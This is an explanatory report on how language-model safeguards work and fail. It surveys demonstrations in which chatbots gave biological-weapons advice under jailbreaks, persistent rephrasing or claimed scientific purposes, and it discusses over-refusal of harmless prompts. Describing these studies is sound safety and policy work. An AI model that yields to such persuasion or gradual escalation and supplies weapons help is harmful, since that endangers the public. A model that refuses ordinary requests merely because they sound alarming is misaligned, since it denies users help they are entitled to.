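# Demonstrations that language models can be made to help with bioweapons, deceive people, leak training data or drop their safeguards

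## What is being attacked, and how to read a demonstration

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. They want the chatbots to answer almost any request, but to refuse some, such as requests for instructions for a biological weapon or for a letter that cheats a pensioner out of her savings. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from giving harmful help.

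Since 2021, researchers, journalists, companies and governments have repeatedly shown that people can get past these safeguards. Some got a model to help with biological weapons, and some used a model to deceive people. Others recovered passages of a model's training text, including private details. Still others measured how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards or remove them entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that developers "still cannot fully prevent" even overtly harmful behaviour such as giving instructions for crimes. How much any single demonstration proves depends on which safeguard it tested and on what happened after the model answered.

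### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A model does not refuse anything at first. Developers first pretrain it by running a large collection of text through it and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) until it predicts that text well. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Meta pretrained Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of the text used in pretraining comes from the public internet. OpenAI lists public web data among the sources for its GPT-5 models, along with data from partners, users and its own trainers.

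A collection of that size includes virology papers, scam emails and home addresses listed on web pages. Developers can remove some of this material. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta left out certain sites that held a lot of personal information. But Meta chose not to filter the rest aggressively, partly because a model trained on hate speech is easier to adapt to detect it. Filtering is also expensive and error-prone, and whether a virology paper is useful or dangerous depends on who reads it.

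The next step is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Meta's annotators wrote prompts that they thought would provoke a bad answer, then wrote the answer the model ought to give, and Meta trained the model on a few thousand such pairs. After that, the annotators stopped writing answers and instead picked the safest of several that the model produced. Meta trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores to train the chatbot to give answers that people would prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When Meta added more safety examples, the model gave fewer harmful answers but also refused more harmless requests. These false refusals stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but were much more common on a set of 210 innocent prompts that merely sounded alarming, such as one for the recipe of a sweet called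 Christmas Crack.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) distinguish between trying to prevent a dangerous capability by removing material from the training data and training a model to resist misuse of a capability it already has. Most of the attacks on refusal depend on the model retaining that capability. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards were supposed to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can also give access to the same knowledge because it can undo the refusals.

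The remaining safeguards are outside the model. A classifier filter is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Two products that Anthropic (2026) made from one new model show this separation. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards. When the filter on Fable 5 catches a biology question, the system passes the question to a less capable model. The filter used to catch many questions it should have let through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's testing, and users could expect far fewer of them when asking about lab results or symptoms.

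*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends text filters as one component among several, because indirect phrasing can often get past them. It also recommends that filters consider the whole conversation, since a harmful purpose may show only over several messages. Some developers also monitor the model's internal activity while it composes an answer. These monitors are harder to evade through wording, but they are not yet dependable either.

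Finally, companies monitor what each customer asks over time for signs of malicious use, and can close the account. This layer is the most likely to catch someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them on different days, although Bengio and colleagues warn that some misuse of this sort is difficult to detect. Monitoring over time requires stored records. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

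Several layers of safeguards protect better than one, even though each lets some harmful requests through. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training stops nine harmful requests in ten, and a filter stops nine in ten of the rest. Then one in a hundred gets through. This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, but an attacker will look for wording that beats both at once, so the real protection is probably worse than the calculation suggests.

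Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Someone who runs one on their own machine can leave out the filter, and has no account for a company to monitor. Any remaining protection has to be in the parameters, which the user can also change.

### Which layers a demonstration tests

When a public chatbot gives someone help with a biological weapon, both its refusal training and its filter have failed. But testers do not always face both. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the tests. That was sensible because the testers wanted to learn what the model could do, but it means their results show rather little about what an ordinary customer could get from the finished product.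 OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" in biological and chemical risk and applies corresponding safeguards.

Demonstrations of deception mainly test refusal training. A fraudulent email may be word for word one that an honest person could send, so a filter has little basis for blocking it. The most likely sign of fraud is the pattern of use, such as a long run of similar messages to strangers, so account monitoring matters more here than in the biological cases.

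Demonstrations that a model leaks training data test the earliest stage of development, when the developer chose and cleaned the pretraining text. They also test whether anything stops the model from outputting that text. Refusal training can teach a model to decline a request for somebody's address, but the address may still be in the parameters.

Attacks on safeguards differ in which ones they must overcome. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot has to beat refusal training and usually a filter. Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that obtained the forbidden output. Rates against a model without filters are not comparable with rates against a model behind them. Retraining an open-weight model tests only the safeguards in its parameters. Experiments that stop once the model has answered barely test account monitoring, and what the public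 knows about it comes mostly from companies' own reports of misuse.

### Red teaming and where it came from

Many of these demonstrations are a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find and fix its faults. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary benchmark to the routine tests a programmer runs after every change, and red teaming to the discovery of new bugs that then need new tests.

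Red teaming began in the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Other accounts begin in the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the colour to the Soviet Union. In both accounts, one side's own people played the adversary. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using teams to simulate attacks on classified systems, and in June 1997 it played the red team in a Defense Department exercise built on mock cyberattacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies set up permanent units to argue against their own side's assumptions. Some security specialists think AI red teaming should not have moved away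 from this tradition. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that it is a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, and that AI teams neglect the parts of a system other than the model.

For chatbots, two early efforts set the pattern. Both are history now, and their numbers describe models that the industry left behind long ago.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot behave badly for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In each attack, a worker held a short conversation with the chatbot on one topic, choosing the more harmful of two possible answers at every turn. These choices gave Anthropic training data as well as a test. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people. Models trained with reinforcement learning from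 human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while models without safety training showed no such trend.

Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 a year later involved more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing. They attacked successive versions over several months, and Meta used their findings in further training. To measure progress, Touvron and colleagues counted the prompts one person could write per hour that drew a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, the count fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new version also rejected, on average, about 90% of the prompts that had worked against the previous one. Meta held back one size of the model for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently.

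Two years after Anthropic's study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *STAR* that the field still had no agreed best practice, which made results hard to compare. *STAR* was a Google DeepMind project with 225 red teamers. How much protection red teaming provides is a separate question from how to read its results.

### Four questions to ask

Any demonstration of harmful help invites the same four questions:

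1. Did the model comply?
2. Was the output correct?
3. Did it make a person more capable than other sources would have?
4. Did harm follow?

Compliance is harder to judge than it looks. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 attacks that the original attackers had already rated. The raters' agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give, and 0.49 when the only choice was success or failure. Part of the difficulty is that some answers are mixed. Red teamers on Llama 2 found that the earliest versions tended to give unsafe answers without comment, while somewhat later ones would say that a topic was inappropriate and then discuss it anyway.

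Judging whether a model's answer is correct takes expertise. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for instructions to build a bomb, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a real answer from a fluent wrong one. A model can also comply without helping, because it may make things up, as the chatbot did in one of Anthropic's published examples before it refused. A transcript may frighten a layman but not impress a chemist, and a layman may miss the one detail in a dull paragraph that a specialist would have wanted to keep out.

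If the text a model produces is also on the first page of a web search, the model has added little beyond convenience. Verma and colleagues recommend that testers sometimes measure the difference between the harm a model can do and the harm a search engine already allows. Uplift is the usual word for how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A transcript can't show uplift; measuring it takes a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. Companies often have to decide on safeguards before good trials exist. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it applied its stricter biological safeguards to the reasoning version, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

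Harm happens in the world, so evidence of it has to come from sources there, such as victims, police files and accounts that a company has closed.

Two versions of a model can respond very differently to the same request for a phishing email. Phishing uses a deceptive message to trick people into giving something up, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person to make them click, pay or reveal something. Touvron and colleagues show how two versions of Llama 2 responded to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. The later version refused, but the earlier one, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning for safety, wrote an email in which a traveller who has lost wallet and phone to robbers begs for money to get home.

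So the model complied. An email like this is correct only if it would work, and nobody tested it on a reader. It was fluent but had blanks for the name and place. It also gave criminals little new capability, because the robbed traveller is an old and familiar fraud, and a criminal without a chatbot could have copied an example or written one in ten minutes. A message tailored to one victim might be different, since researching the victim is the laborious part. The email went into a research paper and caused no harm. It could have done damage only if someone had sent it, a spam filter had missed it, and a recipient had believed it and paid.

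The answer to a later question can also be yes when the answer to an earlier one is no. For example, a model can contribute to harm while providing next to no uplift, if a practised con artist has it write an email they could have written unaided and uses that email to rob somebody.

### Why leaked training data is different

When a model leaks its training data, there are far fewer steps between the output and the harm. Memorization is the storage of passages of training text in a model in a form that can be output again, and extraction is getting the model to output them. If a chatbot prints a private person's telephone number, the disclosure has already happened, whether or not anyone believes the output or has the skill to use it. The leak is less serious if the number was already in the telephone book than if it came from a leaked file.

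Leaks are also easier to verify than laboratory instructions, which experts have to check and may disagree about. A computer can check whether a paragraph from a chatbot matches one on a web page, and when the match runs to hundreds of characters of unusual text, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

That holds only where there is a source text to compare with. The attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected included 916 attempts to get personal information. The chatbot often complied, but some of the addresses it gave were invented. The researchers found other items, such as social security numbers, too difficult to check by hand, and they filtered possible personal details out of the public dataset as a precaution. An address in a chatbot's output is therefore evidence of a leak only if someone finds the same address in the training data, or in a document that the developer very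 probably used.

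## Conversations in which chatbots gave biological weapons help

Most public evidence that chatbots will help with biological weapons consists of conversations in which a tester asks a model how to use a germ or toxin to hurt people and records the advice it gives. The advice may concern acquisition (getting the materials), production (making the weapon from them) or planning (choosing a target and a way to reach it). Testers withhold the most dangerous parts, so everyone else has to trust whoever read the full text. In several of these tests, hardly anyone checked whether the advice was correct.

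### The first tests

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one-hour test in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four. Each group tried to get chatbots to guide it through conceiving, designing and acquiring something likely to cause a pandemic. The groups had GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, as well as GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

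Within the hour, the groups had a list of candidate agents and a good deal of advice on acquiring and producing them. Soice and colleagues judged the answers themselves. They thought the chatbots had pointed to the published methods an expert would have chosen, but had missed a requirement that would have made one option harder.

The safeguards did little to hinder the groups. The chatbots answered most questions freely, occasionally adding a reminder not to misuse the information. When a chatbot refused, the groups could often get the answer by politely claiming to be working for some good purpose. Two groups also used jailbreaks they found by searching the web. The third group presented itself throughout as worried about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

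Soice and colleagues call this a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledge that they kept no detailed records, relying instead on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, so they were not typical members of the public. Soice and colleagues also acknowledge that the chatbots of 2023 could not have enabled a novice to cause a pandemic. They attribute this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about which agents could cause one, and only slightly to the safeguards. They wanted outside specialists to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

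Those models are long obsolete, but a later test used models from 2024 and examined one task in more depth. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the policy research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) describe dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a test case, the production of one live virus. They found that all three models gave accurate guidance, and they argue that the same kind of guidance would apply to other viruses.

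The safeguards had much the same weakness that the MIT students had encountered. A user can get this help by giving a plausible scientific reason for wanting it, according to a summary of the RAND paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). It is hard to train a model to refuse such requests, because a real virologist would ask the same questions in the same words.

Brent and McKelvey judged for themselves that the guidance was accurate, based on the dialogues. They also argue that companies' safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that hands-on laboratory skill is necessary, a claim that trials with real participants can test better than any dialogue can. When they released a first version of the paper in June 2025, they warned that it might already be too late for better tests to make a difference. One of their three models, Llama, is open-weight, so its maker cannot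 recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### One jailbreak on many models

For *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), NBC News reporters tried a single jailbreak, simple enough for any user to send, on several OpenAI models. They collected hundreds of answers, including advice on explosives and on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

The method's success rate varied widely by model. It worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that some ChatGPT users still preferred, and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini. On OpenAI's two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, the reporters got clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts, or 97.2%. GPT-5, the flagship at the time, refused in all 20 tests. These figures cover several kinds of harmful requests, so none is a success rate for biology alone.

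Twenty refusals in a row is a good result but a small sample. A model that complied one time in ten would still refuse 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. GPT-5's refusals also protected only part of ChatGPT, because after ten messages in five hours the product moved free users to GPT-5-mini, which failed about half the time.

The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of them declined. This doesn't show that those four were safer overall, because NBC News used a jailbreak already known to work on OpenAI's models, and another attack might have ranked the companies differently. Less than a year later, different attacks did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to defeat the chemical, biological and cyber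 safeguards of four newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two that withstood every attack, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest model and the strongest.

NBC News withheld the wording of its jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the fault in several of the models. It had sent OpenAI the findings after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities in August 2025. OpenAI had said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before its release in April 2025. *ChatGPT Instructed Researchers on How to Bomb a Sports Hall* (Booth, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gave advice on a biological weapon that summer, during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to run on each other's models.

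### What specialists drew out

In the spring of 2026, several scientists who test chatbots for AI companies gave The New York Times more than a dozen of their conversations with chatbots. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes the conversations but withholds the details that its sources considered dangerous.

An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He said that one evening in the summer of 2025 it gave him advice on making a known pathogen resist treatment, and then on releasing it, including how to cause the most casualties and avoid capture. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He would not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, and he asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen.

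The red teaming worked roughly as it should, since it found the fault before the product's public release. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman thought were insufficient. Outsiders can't check this because the product's name is confidential under the agreement.

Most of the other conversations in the article came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, who sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often simply as a scientist. In one exchange, ChatGPT repeatedly warned him about a planning question and declined to answer it because the information would be "too easy to repurpose for harm". It then gave him a closely related calculation anyway, though he had used no jailbreak. OpenAI replied that the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

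Google and Anthropic also disputed Esvelt's examples. Gemini had given him planning advice about attacks on livestock. Google's biologists reviewed the chats, which came from an earlier model, and judged the information public and harmless. Claude had given him advice on producing a toxin aimed at rodents, which Esvelt believes a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, answered that there is "an enormous difference between a model producing plausible-sounding text" and one giving somebody what they would need to act.

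A scientist in the American Midwest, who wanted to stay anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool for instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. It produced 8,000 words of advice on acquisition and production. He found mistakes in the advice but thought it could still have greatly helped someone with bad intentions. Google said its newest models no longer answer that request.

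The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, more checking than most of these tests received. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the planning advice "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical details would mainly help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it at all, but he too was worried about experienced people with a chatbot.

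So these experts were more worried about trained users than about novices, whereas the MIT exercise had emphasised the risk from novices. The transcripts fit the experts' view, because specialists wrote the questions. Relman and Esvelt know which follow-up questions matter and can recognise a good answer. A layman using the same chatbot might have got much less out of it.

The conversations also cannot show how common these failures were, only that they happened. Scientists who were already worried chose which conversations to share, and the article does not give the number of attempts that ended in a refusal.

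The transcripts are also less independent of the earlier evidence than they look. Esvelt conceived the 2023 MIT exercise, and the same year he helped prepare a demonstration for the White House. ChatGPT had supplied the instructions, and Esvelt had packed the unassembled ingredients into test tubes. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried the box in, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. Esvelt has also consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. This doesn't make the transcripts wrong, but tests by people with no connection to Esvelt deserve extra weight because three of the best-known demonstrations involved him.

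### Refusals under repeated questioning

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a test by AI security researchers at Cisco, a networking equipment maker. They got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering each conversation around the restrictions. The article says the team tested 15 models and had success rates from 8% to 88%.

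Those percentages match the figures in Cisco's May report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 models on many kinds of harmful requests, including hate speech, murder and bomb threats. They are therefore almost certainly not success rates for biological weapons questions. In the categories the report singles out, each model faced about five attacks on average, which Conley and Chang consider too few for a reliable rate. On biology, Cisco has shown only that its researchers got answers from three leading chatbots, not how often such attempts succeed.

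The wider test is still useful because it measured what happens when an attacker keeps trying after a refusal. Conley and Chang first sent every model 2,006 single prompts. They then ran 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, play a role or escalate gradually.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
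| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

For five of these six, refusals weakened when the user persisted, by a factor of nine for GPT-5.4. Refusals strengthened in all three of Amazon's Nova models, one of which had the lowest rate Conley and Chang found in longer conversations, 7.89%. The two rows for Grok are the same model with one setting changed, and a customer using a product built on it may not know which setting the developer chose.

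The rates in the right-hand column are per attack, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could therefore be much higher. The results are also hard to apply to the finished products, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters a company might add and chose many of the prompts for their difficulty. They relied on Cisco's existing labels for which attacks had succeeded rather than judging the answers again.

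According to The Next Web, OpenAI's internal tests had already shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT. Ordinary users have since asked ChatGPT hundreds of such questions, and OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

### Faults found after release

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Both models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, according to the BBC's account in Albanian Daily News, *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi would also recommend other harmful topics nobody had asked about.

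Mindgard did not establish that any of the advice would work. It argued that the safeguards should have kept the models from discussing these subjects at all. It withheld the key details of its method, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot about the jailbreak on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September and says it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC had asked for comment. Moonshot then opened an internal review and told Mindgard that, in Moonshot's own evaluations, its models had generally shown "a high refusal rate for these types of requests". That may well be true, but Cisco's results show that a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when a user persists, so a high refusal rate in internal testing is a weak answer to a working jailbreak. Kimi is also an open-weight model, so fixing Moonshot's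 own service would not fix copies already running elsewhere.

Even a company that controls its models completely can leave an old fault accessible to users. Esvelt told The New York Times that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to refuse questions about a certain agricultural threat. When the newspaper asked such questions, Claude refused, but the product suggested continuing with an earlier version, which described in detail how the threat could do the most damage. Sanderford said this was deliberate, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That reasoning is sound on average, but it was little help in this case. The newspaper also used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the virus from the White House demonstration, nearly three years after OpenAI could have learned of the problem.

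### Is the information already public?

Much of what these chatbots provided was already on the internet or in journals. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, told NBC News that scientists publish detailed methods so that others can repeat their work, and "if you Google it, you will also find that same information". Google and OpenAI have made the same point about particular transcripts. Soice and colleagues also write in the MIT paper that the published instructions were so detailed that a student would hardly need a chatbot to go through them.

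If that were the only consideration, refusing such questions would mostly inconvenience honest people. Safeguards already get in the way of some legitimate scientists.

The usual reply is that finding the right information and using it is much of the work. A search engine returns thousands of pages, and the searcher has to know what to look for, which pages to trust, what order the steps go in and what to do when one fails. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) points out that a language model can combine many sources, explain them to a non-expert and raise considerations the user did not know to ask about. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed. One hypothesis is that the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with, a mistake a patient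 tutor might have corrected. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME, for *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that lack of access to the right expertise was a major reason past attempts at biological weapons failed.

Some of the transcripts fit this reply well. Relman said his chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", and Garraghan described much the same behaviour in Kimi. A web search does not provide unrequested ideas in quite the same way.

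The reply assumes that the model selects and orders the material correctly, but the best direct check found otherwise. Batalis read ten of the answers about biological weapons that oss-120b had given NBC News. Many individual steps looked right, but they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. The model had found the public information but failed to combine it correctly, which is the ability that is supposed to make a chatbot more dangerous than a library. Ten answers from one open-weight model of 2025 don't show what the stronger models released since then can do, and Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion about models from 2024. Still, anyone who relies on the reply should have to show that the assembled advice works as a whole, which few of these tests examined.

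Errors in the advice protect less against trained biologists, who may spot and repair a wrong step, than against novices, who may waste months on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that a plausible but misleading answer could hinder a malicious user more than a refusal does, because it raises the user's confidence in an approach that won't work.

The lack of a comparison group is harder to overcome. None of these tests compared people who had a chatbot with similar people who had only a search engine. The MIT students could also search the web on their own devices during the exercise, so nobody can say how far they would have got without the chatbots. The finding about safeguards still holds. If a company trains its model to refuse biological weapons requests and learns that a journalist got answers to them, it has a fault to fix whether or not the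 answers were any good. But evidence of uplift has to come from controlled trials, such as Anthropic's, in which some people planned a hypothetical weapon with only basic internet resources and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed.

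## How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

If one tester gets advice on a biological weapon from a chatbot, that shows its safeguards can fail. How much effort it took is a better guide to who is likely to get through. Anyone can spend ten minutes on an attack, but if it takes weeks of skilled work, most people will give up, and the company has time to notice those who don't. Researchers have measured this effort by the share of attempts that succeed, the hours of expert time needed and the money spent.

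### Why refusal training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two reasons why refusal training fails, and later tests fit both.

One reason safeguards can be defeated is that developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are compatible on most requests, but an attacker looks for one where they conflict, so that the model can refuse only by going against behavior that training has rewarded in thousands of other situations. Developers can't solve this by always prioritizing refusal, because the model would then also refuse harmless requests, as Meta found with Llama 2.

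Refusal training also covers far fewer situations than the model can handle. Meta's few thousand examples for Llama 2 could not cover everything the model had learned in pretraining. A model may therefore understand a request in a rare language or an odd format without having been trained on any refusals in that form. This gap can widen as models become more capable, because each new kind of input a model learns to read gives users another way to make a harmful request.

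Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt designed attacks around these two faults. The attacks worked on every request in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming of GPT-4 and an early Claude. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. Also in 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed that a computer program could find jailbreaks, and that some of these also worked on commercial chatbots.

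### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate depends on how the tester counts successes and attempts.

A person or a program has to decide which attempts succeeded. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI used an automated judge, then had its red teamers label 600 of the answers. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the success rates it produces will usually be too low.

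Testers also count attempts differently. FAR.AI tried each attack on many harmful requests and measured the share on which it worked. Other testers count single messages or whole conversations. So attack success rates of 75% in one test and 3% in another may reflect equally weak safeguards.

Even an accurate success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. Suppose an attack has an 8% chance of working each time, about the lowest rate that Conley and Chang found in longer conversations with any of Cisco's 15 models. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%.

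The newest models resist single attempts better, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public results page from the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists rates for models from November 2026. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 72% chance against Neon.

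Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. An average success rate of 8% might mean that 8 attacks in 100 always work and the other 92 never do, in which case repeating a failed attack would not help. But an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt has a rising chance of success. An attack that has worked once will probably work again, so with a universal jailbreak nearly all the effort goes into the first success.

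Successes were unevenly spread among the entrants in a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these broke a model's safeguards. If every message had been equally likely to work, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one success, and the average entrant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. Many of the others probably gave up early, but it also looks as if people who had found a working attack kept using it.

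Account bans also reduce the attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt still has an 8% chance of succeeding, and the company closes the account after one failed attempt in ten, on average. Each attempt then has a 9.2% chance (0.92 × 0.10) of leading to a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.092), or about 47%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. With a second account it rises to 71%, and with a third to 85%. Bans therefore protect well only when new accounts are hard to get, for example because each one requires a verified identity.

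### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

The answers they got this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so the attacker gets compliance but poor advice. FAR.AI cites research from 2026 in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable.

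AISI measures a safeguard by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, they attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for the second.

That is real progress, though the two times cover different work. The red teamers had to invent an attack for the second model, but for the first they used one that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. Reusing the new attack would presumably take minutes until the company fixed the fault, and someone who bought or copied it would not need the red teamers' skill. The comparison also involves only two models. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".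 AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that compliance alone may not indicate risk.

The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary widely with the type of request. Davies describes one model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also vary between developers, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. AISI attributes the gap between categories partly to monitoring that covers only one kind of misuse. Categories with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Even within a well-defended category, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

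The evidence that more capable models resist attacks better is weak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. More capable models did slightly better on the whole, but the improvement was nowhere near 40-fold. Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were harder to attack, but only among its own models trained with reinforcement learning. AISI concludes that resistance across companies depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into its defences.

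A more capable model can be easier to attack than a weaker one if its defences have not kept up. For example, an attacker may be able to converse with it in a language that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. *Jailbroken* describes the same coverage problem in safety training, which may not extend to everything a model can do.

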